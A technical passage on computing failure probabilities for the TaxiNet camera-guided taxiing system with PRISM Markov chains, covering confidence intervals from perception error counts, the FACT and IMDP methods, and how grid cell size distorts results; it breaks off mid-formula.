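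One study tested YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on front-camera images from 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and grouped the results by distance in 10-metre bands up to 100 metres. In the nearest band, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, a detection rate of about 0.20. It had not been trained on nuScenes, and the study did not combine detections from successive images, as a real car would.

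Using separate bands roughly doubled the computed probability that the car obeys its rules at low speeds. A slow car can still stop when it is close to the crossing, so its success depends mainly on the nearest band, where detection is best. A pooled matrix uses the detection rate for the whole range, which is lower. With a maximum speed of one cell per step, the computed probability was around 20%, about the same as the detection rate within 10 metres. At higher speeds the car has to start braking earlier, so the more distant bands matter too.

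Badithela and colleagues also changed the matrix to count whether the detector reported any pedestrian in an image, instead of counting each pedestrian, because a car that has to stop for a group needs to detect only one of them. Within 10 metres, the detector reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that contained one (27%), compared with 20% of individual pedestrians. The computed probability of obeying the rules rose again, although neither the detector nor the car had changed.

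## Computing the probability of leaving the taxiway

The perception, controller and movement tables together determine every transition in the Markov chain. The engineer combines them in one program and uses PRISM to compute the probability of each kind of failure. The engineer can also calculate these probabilities by hand for the first few steps, which shows where the risk comes from.

### One program for the whole loop

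The program stores the aircraft's true position and heading cells in the variables `cte` and `he`, and the network's estimates in `cte_est` and `he_est`. Another variable, called `a` below, holds the latest steering command, and `k` counts the control steps. The last variable, `pc`, is a program counter. Its value decides which part of the loop acts next:

| `pc` | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | check on the image |
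| 1 | position estimate |
| 2 | heading estimate |
| 3 | steering command |
| 4 | movement |

After the movement, `pc` returns to 0 and `k` goes up by one. The check at `pc` = 0 matters only if the system has a run-time guard, because without one every image passes.

Three lines show how the tables become code. The first is adapted from a TaxiNet model published by Păsăreanu and colleagues. The other two encode one entry from the controller table and one from the movement table in the same form.

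```
[] he=0 & pc=2 -> 0.675:(pc'=3)&(he_est'=0)
     + 0.304:(pc'=3)&(he_est'=1) + 0.021:(pc'=3)&(he_est'=2);
[] cte_est=0 & he_est=1 & pc=3 -> (a'=2)&(pc'=4);
[] cte=0 & he=0 & a=2 & pc=4 & k<N -> (cte'=2)&(he'=2)&(k'=k+1)&(pc'=0);
```

The part before each arrow is a condition, and the part after it lists the possible changes. The first line applies when the aircraft is heading straight and the next step is to estimate its heading. It contains the first row of the heading table, for the estimates "straight", "left" and "right". The second line sets the command to 2, which means "right", if the heading estimate is "left" and the estimated position is the centre. The third line then moves a centred aircraft to the near-right cell, pointing right.

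Without the program counter, the conditions on lines for different parts of the loop could hold at once. In a Markov chain, PRISM would then choose among those lines with equal probability. The controller might act on an estimate from the previous position, or the aircraft might move twice on one command.

The order of updates can also cause mistakes. Expressions to the right of the arrow use the values from before the update, as PRISM's *Commands* page explains, but the movement rules move the aircraft sideways in the direction of its new heading. A line that calculated the new position from `he` would use the old heading and move the aircraft wrongly. Writing out the resulting cells, as in the third line above, avoids this problem.

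The number of transitions per cycle is a matter of convenience. Watson and colleagues use three, one each for perception, controller and movement. Three control steps take 9 transitions in their model and 15 in a model with five transitions per cycle. A bound such as `F<=3` on the query counts transitions, so an engineer who expects it to count control steps will get a probability of zero from either model, because the aircraft has not yet moved three times.

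The step counter needs the same care. Watson and colleagues start their timer at 1 and stop the run when the timer reaches the chosen length, so a run of length 20 contains 19 movements. Their formula for the same run raises the transition matrix to the 20th power, which would be 20 movements. One step makes little difference over a run this long, but over a run of three or four it can determine whether a failure is possible at all.

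### Runs that stop, and lines that are missing

A run ends when the aircraft leaves the taxiway, turns too far or reaches the horizon. No line of the program applies after that, so the final state has no outgoing transition, which is a deadlock in PRISM's terminology. By default, PRISM adds a transition from the state back to itself and prints a warning, according to its *Loading And Building A Model* page. The added loop makes failure states absorbing, as the calculation requires.

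The same repair can hide a mistake. Suppose the engineer forgets the movement line for an aircraft that is told to steer straight in state (2, 2), near the right edge of the centre. Every run that reaches this point deadlocks, and after PRISM's repair the aircraft counts as safe for the rest of the run. The calculation below shows that almost every early excursion passes through this transition, so the excursion probability for N = 4 would fall from 0.91% to less than 0.01%.

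The query `filter(print, "deadlock")` lists all deadlock states. In a correct program, each is either a failure state or has `k` equal to N. Another useful check is to run the program with a perfect perception table before entering the measured one. Both failure probabilities should then be zero, matching the hand check of the controller and movement tables.

### The two queries

Păsăreanu and colleagues ask for two probabilities:

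```
P=? [ F cte=-1 ]
P=? [ F he=-1 ]
```

The first gives the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, which means a cross-track error above 8 metres. The second gives the probability of a heading error above 35 degrees. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight.

Neither query includes the horizon because the step counter already limits the run. If the engineer leaves N as an undefined constant, PRISM can repeat a query for a range of values of N and plot the results.

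### Three steps to the edge

For N = 4, which allows three control steps, the excursion probability is easy to calculate by hand. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not give the probabilities below, which are calculated from the published perception, controller and movement tables, with intermediate results rounded.

The aircraft begins in state (0, 0). In this position cell, TaxiNet's published error rates give a probability of 0.842 for an estimate in the centre, 0.148 for one on the right and 0.010 for one on the left. The left and right probabilities each include both the near and far cells, because the controller treats them alike. Combining these rates with the heading rates gives the probability of each command.

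| Command | Estimates that lead to it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| straight | centre and straight; left of centre and pointing right; right of centre and pointing left | 0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614 |
| right | centre and pointing left; left of centre and straight or pointing left | 0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.266 |
| left | centre and pointing right; right of centre and straight or pointing right | 0.842 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.696 = 0.121 |

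(The rounded probabilities add up to 1.001.) The correct command is "straight", so the aircraft steers wrongly in nearly four cases out of ten, more than twice as often to the right as to the left. Most of the wrong turns to the right come from the network estimating "left" when the heading is straight.

A wrong turn to the right puts the aircraft in (2, 2), near right and pointing right. It should then steer left. If it steers straight instead, it moves to (4, 2), at the far right and still pointing right. In the near-right cell, the network estimates that the aircraft is on the right with probability about 0.66 and in the centre with probability about 0.34. The command is "straight" if the network estimates the centre and a straight heading, or the right-hand side and a heading to the left. The probability of steering straight is therefore 0.34 × 0.377 + 0.66 × 0.107 = 0.199.

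In the far-right cell, the aircraft has to steer left again, and another "straight" takes it off the taxiway. The position estimates here have probabilities of about 0.76 and 0.24, so the probability of wrongly choosing "straight" is 0.76 × 0.107 + 0.24 × 0.377 = 0.172.

The whole path, (0, 0) → (2, 2) → (4, 2) → off the taxiway, therefore has probability

0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091.

The only other way to leave the taxiway in three steps is the mirror image on the left, through (1, 1) and (3, 1), which adds less than 0.0001 to the probability. TaxiNet recognises a heading to the left in 95.7% of images, so an aircraft drifting left nearly always gets the command to turn back. The total excursion probability for N = 4 is 0.914%, almost all of it on the right-hand side.

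This breakdown is more useful to a developer than the total. Suppose retraining reduced the probability that TaxiNet mistakes a straight heading for "left" to 0.021, the same as for "right". The probability of wrongly turning right from the centre would fall from 0.266 to 0.028, and the excursion probability for N = 4 would fall to about 0.1%. In the heading table, only the row for a straight heading would change, with the probability of a correct estimate rising from 0.675 to 0.958.

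The probability also depends on the starting state. If the aircraft began in (2, 2) instead of (0, 0), its probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps would be about 6%. A published probability for a centred start therefore doesn't apply to an aircraft that arrives at a waypoint near the edge.

### Turning too far

A heading failure can happen one step sooner. An aircraft in (2, 2) that gets the command "right" turns past 35 degrees. It gets that command when the network estimates the centre and a heading to the left, which has probability 0.34 × 0.107, or about 0.036. The probability of reaching (2, 2) is 0.266, so the probability of this failure is 0.266 × 0.036, a little under 1%. With the much smaller contribution from the left-hand side, the heading failure probability for N = 3 is about 0.98%.

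The third step adds two groups of runs. In the first, the aircraft steers straight and then fails in the same way one step later, which adds about 0.60 percentage points. In the second, the aircraft reaches the far-right cell and steers further right, which adds about 0.14 percentage points. The total for N = 4 is 1.71% before rounding.

In the second group, the aircraft would presumably cross the edge a moment later, but the model ends the run first. Counting these runs as excursions would raise the excursion probability for N = 4 from 0.91% to 1.05%.

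Statisticians call failures competing risks when whichever comes first rules out the other. Neither probability is then a good measure of safety on its own. For example, a controller that always steers left takes the aircraft from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then past the heading limit, so every run fails at the second step. A developer who looked only at the excursion probability, which is zero, would prefer this controller to the real one.

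Since no run can end in both failures, the aircraft fails in one way or the other with probability 0.91% + 1.71%, or about 2.6%, for N = 4. PRISM can compute the sum directly:

```
P=? [ F (cte=-1 | he=-1) ]
```

If the model instead let the aircraft continue after a heading error, a run could contain both failures, and adding the two probabilities would count that run twice. The query with "or" would still be correct. To compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway before it turns too far, an engineer could use the operator U ("until"). PRISM's *Property Specification* page has an example that uses it to check whether one process finishes before another. For the aircraft, the query would be `P=? [ he!=-1 U cte=-1 ]`, which requires the heading to stay within its limit until the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

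### Longer horizons

The calculation becomes tedious by hand after three steps, because the aircraft can return to the centre, drift out again and reach the edge by many routes. Repeatedly multiplying by the transition matrix accounts for all these routes. The next table gives the results. The last row is an extrapolation from the risk per step, which hardly changes after the first several steps.

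| Horizon N | Control steps | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.98% | 0.98% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.91% | 1.71% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9 | about 7.1% | about 8.6% | about 16% |
| 30 | 29 | about 21% | about 26% | about 47% |

These probabilities are high. In the model, the aircraft fails within nine steps in about one in six runs, and within 29 steps in almost half.

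Extrapolating from the N = 4 result would underestimate the risk in longer runs. Three independent runs of three steps would give an excursion probability of 2.7%, but the chain gives 7.1% for a single run of nine steps. This is because each short run would begin in the safest state, whereas in a long run the aircraft is often already off-centre. From about the seventh step, an aircraft that has not yet failed has roughly a 1.0% chance per step of leaving the taxiway and a 1.3% chance of turning too far.

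Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results as curves over N, for the system with and without a run-time guard, but do not tabulate the values. For N = 30, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute the excursion probability of the guarded system, and about as long for the other queries. PRISM builds only the states that the aircraft can reach. From a centred start, that excludes two of the 15 combinations of position and heading, (3, 2) and (4, 1), because the aircraft could enter them only from beyond the edge.

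Fast computation makes it practical to try many variants. This suited Boeing, which was interested in trends while its system was at an early stage, such as that a more accurate network would make the whole system safer. Watson and colleagues similarly advise taking their computed probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models are high-level abstractions.

The trend in the computed probability deserves more trust than its absolute value, provided that the grid, the movement rules and the horizon stay the same when two networks are compared. Any faults in these then affect both results, though not necessarily equally. For example, a simplification that leaves out small steering corrections may penalise a network with many small errors more than one with a few large ones. The developer should also compare the sum of both failure probabilities, for the reason shown by the always-left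 controller.

### What the probability means for one run

The excursion probability of 7.1% for N = 10 is per run of nine control steps from a centred start, not per hour, kilometre or flight. If the model's assumptions held, about 71 of 1,000 such runs would end off the taxiway.

Converting the risk per step into a rate over time requires the duration of a step, which the model doesn't contain. At 5 metres per second, a step could last anywhere from about 1.1 to 3.2 seconds. The settled risk of about 1.0% per step corresponds to one excursion in roughly 100 steps, which is one in just under two minutes of taxiing with the shorter duration and one in about five minutes with the longer. Both rates are compatible with the same Markov chain, and a different speed would change them.

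Choosing a convenient duration, such as the time between two camera images, would not solve this. In a tenth of a second, the aircraft travels half a metre and cannot cross a cell 3.2 metres wide. The movement table would need smaller cells, or the state would have to include the position inside each cell. The current model allows one estimate for each cell crossed, although a real camera would probably take many images in that time. Whether the extra images would help depends on whether their errors are independent.

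Computing a rate would also require a rule for what happens after a run, including how many legs an hour of taxiing contains and the state in which each leg begins. Without that rule, the result should be reported as a probability, along with N and the starting state.

### An average over images

Păsăreanu and colleagues call their analysis average-case. Each entry in the perception table is an average over all test images from one cell, easy and hard alike, so the probability that PRISM computes from these entries is also average-case.

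An average failure probability can hide dangerous conditions. Suppose a system fails in 0.5% of runs on nine days out of ten, and in 21.5% on the tenth, when there is fog. Its average is 2.6%, the same as TaxiNet's for N = 4, but nobody should use it in fog. The TaxiNet chain also mixes conditions within a run, because it draws each estimate from the whole set of images. One step may use the error from a dark image and the next the error from a bright one. Separate chains for bright and dark conditions address this problem.

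A worst-case analysis does not use error rates. In their study of assumptions, Păsăreanu and colleagues let the network return any estimate at any time and work out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. If nothing restricts the estimates in the five-cell model, three bad ones in a row take the aircraft from the centre off the taxiway, so the highest possible excursion probability for N = 4 is 1. The average-case result of 0.91% accounts for how often TaxiNet would make those three mistakes on images like the ones in its test set.

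Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that the average is worth knowing because it shows whether the system is at least safe under typical conditions. It is more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one, since a low average would not show what happens in fog or at another airport. A failure probability of 16% in nine steps is reason enough to retrain the network, unless the engineer can show that the coarse grid or the movement rules account for most of it.

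## Confidence intervals on the computed probability

The excursion probability of 0.91% for N = 4 comes from one set of 11,108 images. Another set, taken in the same conditions, would give slightly different counts, and PRISM would return a slightly different probability. A confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could reasonably be. (The TaxiNet figures below are calculations from the published counts, unless the text attributes them to a paper.)

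### The interval for one error rate

TaxiNet placed 151 of the 629 far-right images in the centre cell, a rate of 0.24. If the images are independent draws, the standard error of this rate is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 629), or 0.017. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.21 to 0.27. If many engineers each collected 629 such images and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

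Rows with more images give narrower intervals. TaxiNet classified a straight heading as "left" in 2,139 of 7,035 images, and the interval for that rate is 0.293 to 0.315. The width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so halving the width of the far-right interval would take about 2,500 images instead of 629.

The calculation fails for errors that were never observed, because the standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the rate at which a count at or below the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and its lower end is the rate at which a count at or above the observed one has that same probability. For 151 of 629, the Clopper-Pearson interval is almost the same as the interval above.

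The chain uses all the rates in a row of the perception table. If each rate has its own 95% interval, the probability that every interval contains its true rate is below 95%. Simultaneous confidence intervals are wide enough that they all contain their true rates with 95% probability.

### From the error rates to the failure probability

An engineer could run PRISM twice, with every error rate at its lower end and then at its upper end, but the results would not be reliable bounds. The rates in a row must add up to one, so they cannot all be high together, and some errors make a particular failure less likely. FACT, a tool whose theory comes from Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, looks for the worst combination instead. It works as follows:

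1. The engineer replaces each measured probability in the PRISM program with a symbol and enters the counts behind it.
2. FACT uses PRISM to derive an algebraic formula for the failure probability in terms of these symbols.
3. It calculates simultaneous intervals for the symbols in each row.
4. It finds the minimum and maximum of the formula, keeping every symbol within its interval and every row's total at one.

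For TaxiNet with N = 4, nearly all of the excursion probability comes from the path through the near-right and far-right cells. The formula for this path is short enough to write out:

```
(p0*x1 + pL*(x0+x1)) * (r0*z0 + rR*z1 + rL*z2) * (h0*z0 + hR*z1)
```

Here p, r and h are the position rows for the centre, near-right and far-right cells, and 0, L and R mark estimates in the centre, on the left and on the right. The heading rows for an aircraft pointing straight and right are x and z, and 0, 1 and 2 mark the estimates "straight", "left" and "right". The brackets give the probabilities of the three wrong commands on the path, which are 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172.

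To get 95% confidence overall from a formula with m rows, FACT gives each row a confidence level of 0.95 to the power 1/m, so that the levels multiply to 0.95. The full TaxiNet formula has eight rows, so each needs 99.4%. Multiplying the levels is valid only if the rows are statistically independent. *FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) also describes an optional search that shifts confidence between rows, for example by accepting a slightly wider interval for a row with plenty of data. The search narrowed the final interval by up to 14% in the paper's case studies, but it is slow and therefore off by default.

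Applying these steps by hand to the formula above gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.4% for the excursion probability. This interval is cautious because the maximum assumes that the sample understated the risk in every row at once, whereas sampling errors in different rows normally cancel in part. The usual approximation, which adds the variances of these errors, gives a narrower interval of about 0.80% to 1.03%.

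The same approximation shows which images to collect next. Nearly three-quarters of the variance comes from the heading row for an aircraft pointing right and about a sixth from the far-right position row, even though the far-right row has a third as many images. The heading row matters more because it enters the formula twice and because the harmful estimate "left" occurred in only 211 images. Doubling the number of right-heading images would narrow the interval by about 20%, compared with about 4% for doubling the number of far-right images.

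One worked example in the 2015 paper has intervals that are too wide. It concerns a web application that must handle at least 2% of requests without using two of its servers. The probability of this is the product of two probabilities, estimated from counts of 3,174 out of 5,884 and 187 out of 3,174. Calinescu and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.0195 to 0.0461, which includes the 2% threshold, and then narrow it to 0.0208 to 0.0449 with the optional search. Their formula multiplies a standard error by 2.24, but the reported numbers match a multiplier of 5.0, the square of 2.24. A multiplier of about 2.6, which allows for the three possible outcomes in each row, gives an interval of 0.026 to 0.039, so the requirement is clearly met without any search. If the tool itself squares the multiplier, its other intervals are also wider than necessary, though this error is conservative.

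### FACT's results for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT to calculate intervals for both kinds of failure at N = 4, at confidence levels from 0.95 to 0.99. They plot the intervals but don't list the endpoints. The plot's scale goes up to 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and 0.06 for turning too far. The intervals are narrower for the system with a run-time guard than for the system without one. Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend adding data wherever an interval is too wide to be useful.

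The FACT program printed for the unguarded system swaps two counts from the confusion matrix, in which TaxiNet classifies 40 centre images as left and 604 as right. The swap raises the probability that a centred aircraft wrongly turns right from 0.27 to 0.40, and the excursion probability for N = 4 from 0.91% to 1.37%. The PRISM program for the same system and the FACT program for the guarded one have the counts in the correct order. If the plotted intervals came from the printed program, they are centred on the wrong value, and the swap accounts for part of the guard's apparent benefit in that plot.

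FACT could not get beyond N = 4 within a two-hour limit, and the excursion probability was the harder of the two to calculate. PRISM needs less than a tenth of a second for N = 30 when the probabilities are plain numbers. FACT is slower because it has to keep the probabilities as symbols. Every control step multiplies in one position symbol and one heading symbol, so a path has six factors for N = 4 and eighteen for N = 10, and the number of paths grows as well. FACT then has to find the minimum and maximum of the resulting formula, which also takes a lot of computation.

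Very small probabilities caused a different problem. For the guarded system, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated intervals for the probability, on the order of one in a million, that the guard rejects so many images in a row that the system aborts. An interval should widen as the confidence level rises, but some of these did not. They suspect that Gurobi, the optimisation program FACT uses, cannot handle such small numbers. They add that the intervals are not necessarily wrong, since those at the lower levels may be wider than necessary. An engineer who must demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million would still need a tool that is reliable at that scale.

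### Faster formulas

*Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) presents fPMC, FACT's successor for the algebraic step, which is designed for chains with many symbols. fPMC divides the chain into fragments, each with a single entry state, and derives a small formula for each fragment. It then replaces every fragment with one state, derives a formula for the resulting much smaller chain, and returns all the formulas together, so no single formula has to describe every path.

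Fang and colleagues tested fPMC on a currency-trading system, a vending-machine controller and a communication process modelled on honeybees. It finished all 186 analyses within the 60-minute limit for each, while Storm finished 92 and PRISM 55. Its formulas were also much quicker to evaluate. In one case, evaluation took 16 milliseconds, compared with more than two hours for Storm's formula. Faster evaluation helps FACT, which has to evaluate the formula many times while it searches for the minimum and maximum.

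None of these systems has a camera loop, and Păsăreanu and colleagues found fPMC not yet mature enough for their TaxiNet models. fPMC may also help less with a chain like TaxiNet's than the totals suggest. Storm was usually faster than fPMC on chains with up to 20 symbols, and the TaxiNet program for FACT has only 17 once the last probability in each row is written as one minus the others. Even if the formula is computed faster, its minimum and maximum must still be found. More recent work on camera loops avoids the formula by giving the intervals directly to the model checker.

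### Errors that never occurred

TaxiNet never estimated "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so the chain gives this error a probability of zero. But a network that made the error an average of once per 1,000 images would still have a 12% chance of producing no example in 2,101. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.14%, found by solving (1 − rate)²¹⁰¹ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of images gives almost the same answer.

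The effect on the heading-failure probability for N = 3 is easy to calculate. The aircraft must first wrongly turn left from the centre, which has probability 0.121 and takes it to state (1, 1). It then turns too far if the controller steers left again. An estimate of "right" leads to that command when the network places the aircraft in the centre or on the right, which has probability 0.628 in this cell. The missing error therefore adds at most

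0.121 × 0.628 × 0.0014 = 0.0001,

or about 0.01 percentage points, to a failure probability of 0.98%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues made the same comparison with FACT, calculating intervals for this failure at N = 3 with and without symbols for the errors that never occurred. The intervals differed very little, but the extra symbols increased the running time from 5.8 to 140.7 seconds. With them, FACT produced no results for longer horizons, for the excursion probability or for the guarded system. The published intervals for N = 4 therefore leave these errors out. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that analysing the network itself might prove some of these errors impossible, which would justify omitting them.

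The position table has zeros too. TaxiNet placed none of the 629 far-right images on the left, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to 0.48%. Errors at that rate would also add about 0.01 percentage points to the excursion probability for N = 4.

Zero counts make little difference here because TaxiNet fails so often in other ways. If a system must keep its failure probability below one in a million, an extra 0.01 percentage points would be 100 times the permitted total. If a single wrong estimate could cause the failure, an engineer would need about 3 million images without that error to show that it occurs in fewer than one in a million.

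### An interval on every transition

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the intervals directly into the model, making it an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). The example is a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. The network outputs only "detected" or "not detected", so each distance cell needs one interval, for the probability of detection.

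They use Clopper-Pearson intervals, whose coverage never falls below the stated level. For all the intervals to contain their true values with probability at least 1 − a, they calculate each one at level 1 − a/|S|, where |S| is the number of cells. Each interval then misses its true value with probability at most a/|S|, and the probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of these bounds, which is a. This union bound holds even if the errors in different intervals are related. With 20 cells and an overall level of 95%, each interval needs a level of 99.75%.

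TaxiNet has several possible estimates in every row, so the allowance has to cover each entry, not just each cell. The two tables have 25 and 9 entries, so they need 34 intervals, each at a level of 99.85%. For the rate at which TaxiNet places far-right images in the centre, this widens the interval from 0.21 to 0.27 for a single 95% interval to about 0.19 to 0.30, a smaller increase than the number of entries might suggest.

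PRISM accepts such models directly, but every interval must have a lower end above zero because, as Cleaveland and colleagues explain, the model-checking algorithms require the same set of possible transitions for all values within the intervals. The Clopper-Pearson interval for an error that never occurred starts at zero, so the engineer must either leave out the transition or enter a tiny positive lower end. For an upper bound on the probability of failure over a fixed number of steps, `[0.000000001,0.0014]` is the safer choice, since it keeps the error possible without noticeably changing the result.

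Longer horizons are no longer a problem with intervals in the model, because the model checker finds the worst values one step at a time and each extra control step adds little computation. However, the resulting interval is wider. FACT treats each error rate as one unknown number that stays the same throughout the run, while an IMDP lets the rate take a different value within its interval in every state and at every step. For example, the heading row for an aircraft pointing right could have one set of values in the near-right cell and another in the far-right cell, although both describe the same table.

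Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with YOLO11, an object-detection network. The car crashed in 330 of 500 braking runs, which puts the true collision probability between 0.62 and 0.70 at 95% confidence. Models built from detection rates without confidence intervals never gave a range that contained the true probability of stopping safely. Adding confidence intervals was enough when the cells were small, but larger cells also required wider intervals to allow for changes in the detection rate within a cell.

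Their guarantee also requires a cautious movement model. With TaxiNet's published movement table, intervals on the error rates would give bounds only for the simplified aircraft model.

### When the images come from the same few runs

All these intervals assume independent images. If many of the images are neighbouring video frames, their number overstates how much the engineer knows.

Survey statisticians correct for correlated errors with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images from each run and ρ is the correlation between errors on two images from the same run. Dividing the total number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would provide the same information.

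Suppose the 629 far-right images came from 30 runs with about 21 images each, and ρ is 0.5. These values are illustrative, since the published counts do not show how the images divide into runs. The design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11, so the 629 images carry about as much information as 57 independent images. The interval for the rate of 0.24 then extends from 0.13 to 0.35, more than three times as wide as before. To narrow it much, the engineer would need more runs, because taking ten times as many frames from the same 30 runs would raise the effective sample size only from 57 to 60.

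If the same design effect applied to every row, the narrower of the two intervals for the excursion probability at N = 4 would widen from 0.80%–1.03% to roughly 0.5%–1.3%. The 2,101 left-heading images would count as 191, so errors never observed among them could have a rate of up to 1.6% instead of 0.14%. Such errors could then add up to about 0.12 percentage points to the heading-failure probability for N = 3, instead of 0.01.

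The CARLA study also computes its Clopper-Pearson intervals as if every image were an independent draw. Its 181,000 images come from 500 runs, so a cell 5 metres long contains roughly nine images from each run. If the correlation ρ between images from the same run is 0.5, the intervals should be more than twice as wide.

An engineer who knows which run each image came from doesn't have to guess ρ. The simplest method is to draw whole runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, then rebuild the perception table and run PRISM again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval, at any horizon that PRISM can handle. At a tenth of a second per calculation, 10,000 repetitions take about 17 minutes. The method cannot produce an error that is absent from every run, so zero counts still need their own upper bound.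 It also corrects only the uncertainty in the measured error rates, so if errors persist from one image to the next during operation, the chain itself has to change.

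## How cell size changes the answer

Besides sampling error, the computed probability contains errors that come from dividing the taxiway into cells, and these remain however many images the engineer collects. The network's error rate varies within a cell, but the perception table contains only an average. The aircraft's exact position affects where it goes next, but the chain records only the cell. And the movement table moves the aircraft by whole cells, although a real aircraft may cross only part of one. (The TaxiNet probabilities below are calculations from published tables, and the small examples are invented.)

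### An average that depends on the images

Suppose the network's error rate is 0.1 in the inner half of the near-right cell, from 1.6 to 3.2 metres, and 0.5 in the outer half, from 3.2 to 4.8 metres. The rate in the table then depends on where in the cell the test images come from.

| Test images | Error rate in the table |
|---|---|
| 80% from the inner half | 0.18 |
| spread evenly | 0.30 |
| 80% from the outer half | 0.42 |

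All three figures are too high for an aircraft that has just drifted into the cell from the centre, because it is in the inner half, where the true rate is 0.1. They are too low for an aircraft coming back from the edge, for which the true rate is 0.5. More images from the same positions would make each figure more precise but would not correct the error.

Images recorded during normal operation would at least give an average that reflects where in the cell the aircraft spends its time. But the chain uses that average at every step, even when the aircraft, given its recent path, is much more likely to be in one half of the cell than the other.

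### When merged states still form a Markov chain

Suppose an error leaves the aircraft in the same half of the cell, while a correct estimate returns it to the centre. If the aircraft is equally likely to start in either half, the first error has probability 0.3, the same as in a table made from evenly spread images. But longer runs of errors are more likely than the one-cell chain predicts.

| Errors in a row | One cell with rate 0.3 | Two halves with rates 0.1 and 0.5 |
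|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0156 |

After one error, the aircraft is in the outer half with probability 5/6, so the next error has probability 0.43. The present cell alone doesn't determine the probability of the next step, so the sequence of cells is not a Markov chain.

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition under which a Markov chain remains one after its states are merged, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem. A chain is lumpable for a given grouping of its states if all states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) adds that the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if this condition holds.

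Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where every day is rainy, snowy or nice. Rainy and snowy days are each followed by a nice day with probability 1/4, so the two can be merged into "bad weather" without loss. The two halves of the near-right cell can't be merged without loss because they lead back to the centre with different probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5.

TaxiNet's near-right and far-right cells also fail this condition. An aircraft pointing right has a 0.172 probability of leaving the taxiway in the next step from the far-right cell, but cannot leave it in one step from the near-right cell. For a real aircraft, no grid is likely to satisfy the condition exactly, because a few centimetres always make some difference. The engineer can only try to keep the differences within each cell small.

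### Movement in whole cells

Rounding can distort the result even more than averaging. Suppose each error in the two-halves example now moves the aircraft outwards by 1.6 metres, half a cell. An aircraft that enters from the centre must make two errors in a row to pass through the cell, and the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the model rounds the movement up to a whole cell, the aircraft passes through after one error, with probability 0.3. If the model rounds down, the aircraft never passes through.

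No published study appears to report TaxiNet's excursion probability for a range of cell sizes. Păsăreanu and colleagues named finer cells as future work, and both Watson and colleagues and Scarbro and colleagues kept a grid of 15 states. The closest study is *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, in which Păsăreanu and colleagues varied the number of position cells from 3 to 101 and measured the computation needed to work out which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. The model of the controller and aircraft grew from 99 to 92,709 states, and the running time rose from 0.08 to 82 seconds.

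However, the same paper gives a perception table for three position cells, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centre line. The three-cell model uses the same number of images, heading table, and steering and movement rules as the five-cell model, so the two can be compared.

| | Three position cells | Five position cells |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a cell | about 5.3 m | 3.2 m |
| Correct estimates in the centre cell | 96.2% | 84.2% |
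| Fewest steps from the centre line to off the taxiway | 2 | 3 |
| Leaves the taxiway within 3 steps | 13.4% | 0.91% |
| Leaves the taxiway within 5 steps | not calculated | 3.3% |

With three cells instead of five, the network appears more accurate at the centre, but the aircraft is almost 15 times as likely to leave the taxiway within three steps. The main reason is that two wrong commands are enough to take it off the taxiway. The aircraft wrongly turns right from the centre with probability 0.294 and then wrongly steers straight with probability 0.214, so the probability that it has left the taxiway after two steps is 6.3%, compared with zero for five cells.

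Part of the difference arises because each step is longer in the three-cell model. Three steps of 5.3 metres and five steps of 3.2 metres both allow 16 metres of sideways movement, so the fairer comparison is between 13.4% and 3.3%, which still differ by a factor of four. In the five-cell model, the network makes a new estimate every 3.2 metres instead of every 5.3, and each estimate is another chance to correct the course.

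Smaller cells would not make this model converge on the true answer. With 101 cells, each about 16 centimetres wide, the aircraft would need at least 51 steps to leave the taxiway, so the excursion probability for N = 30 would be zero for any network. The aircraft could also turn by a whole heading cell, about 23 degrees, while moving 16 centimetres sideways. A meaningful comparison of cell sizes needs a step of fixed duration and a movement table recalculated from the aircraft's speed and steering for each grid.

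### A bound on the error from the grid

For some systems, theory limits how much error a grid can introduce. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate (2014), in *FAUST²*, describe a tool that turns a model with continuous states into a finite Markov chain for PRISM. It picks one point in each cell and uses the transition probabilities from that point for the whole cell. As *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) warns about a similar grid, this is inaccurate if the probabilities vary much across a cell. The FAUST² bound makes the warning quantitative:

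error ≤ n × h × δ × V

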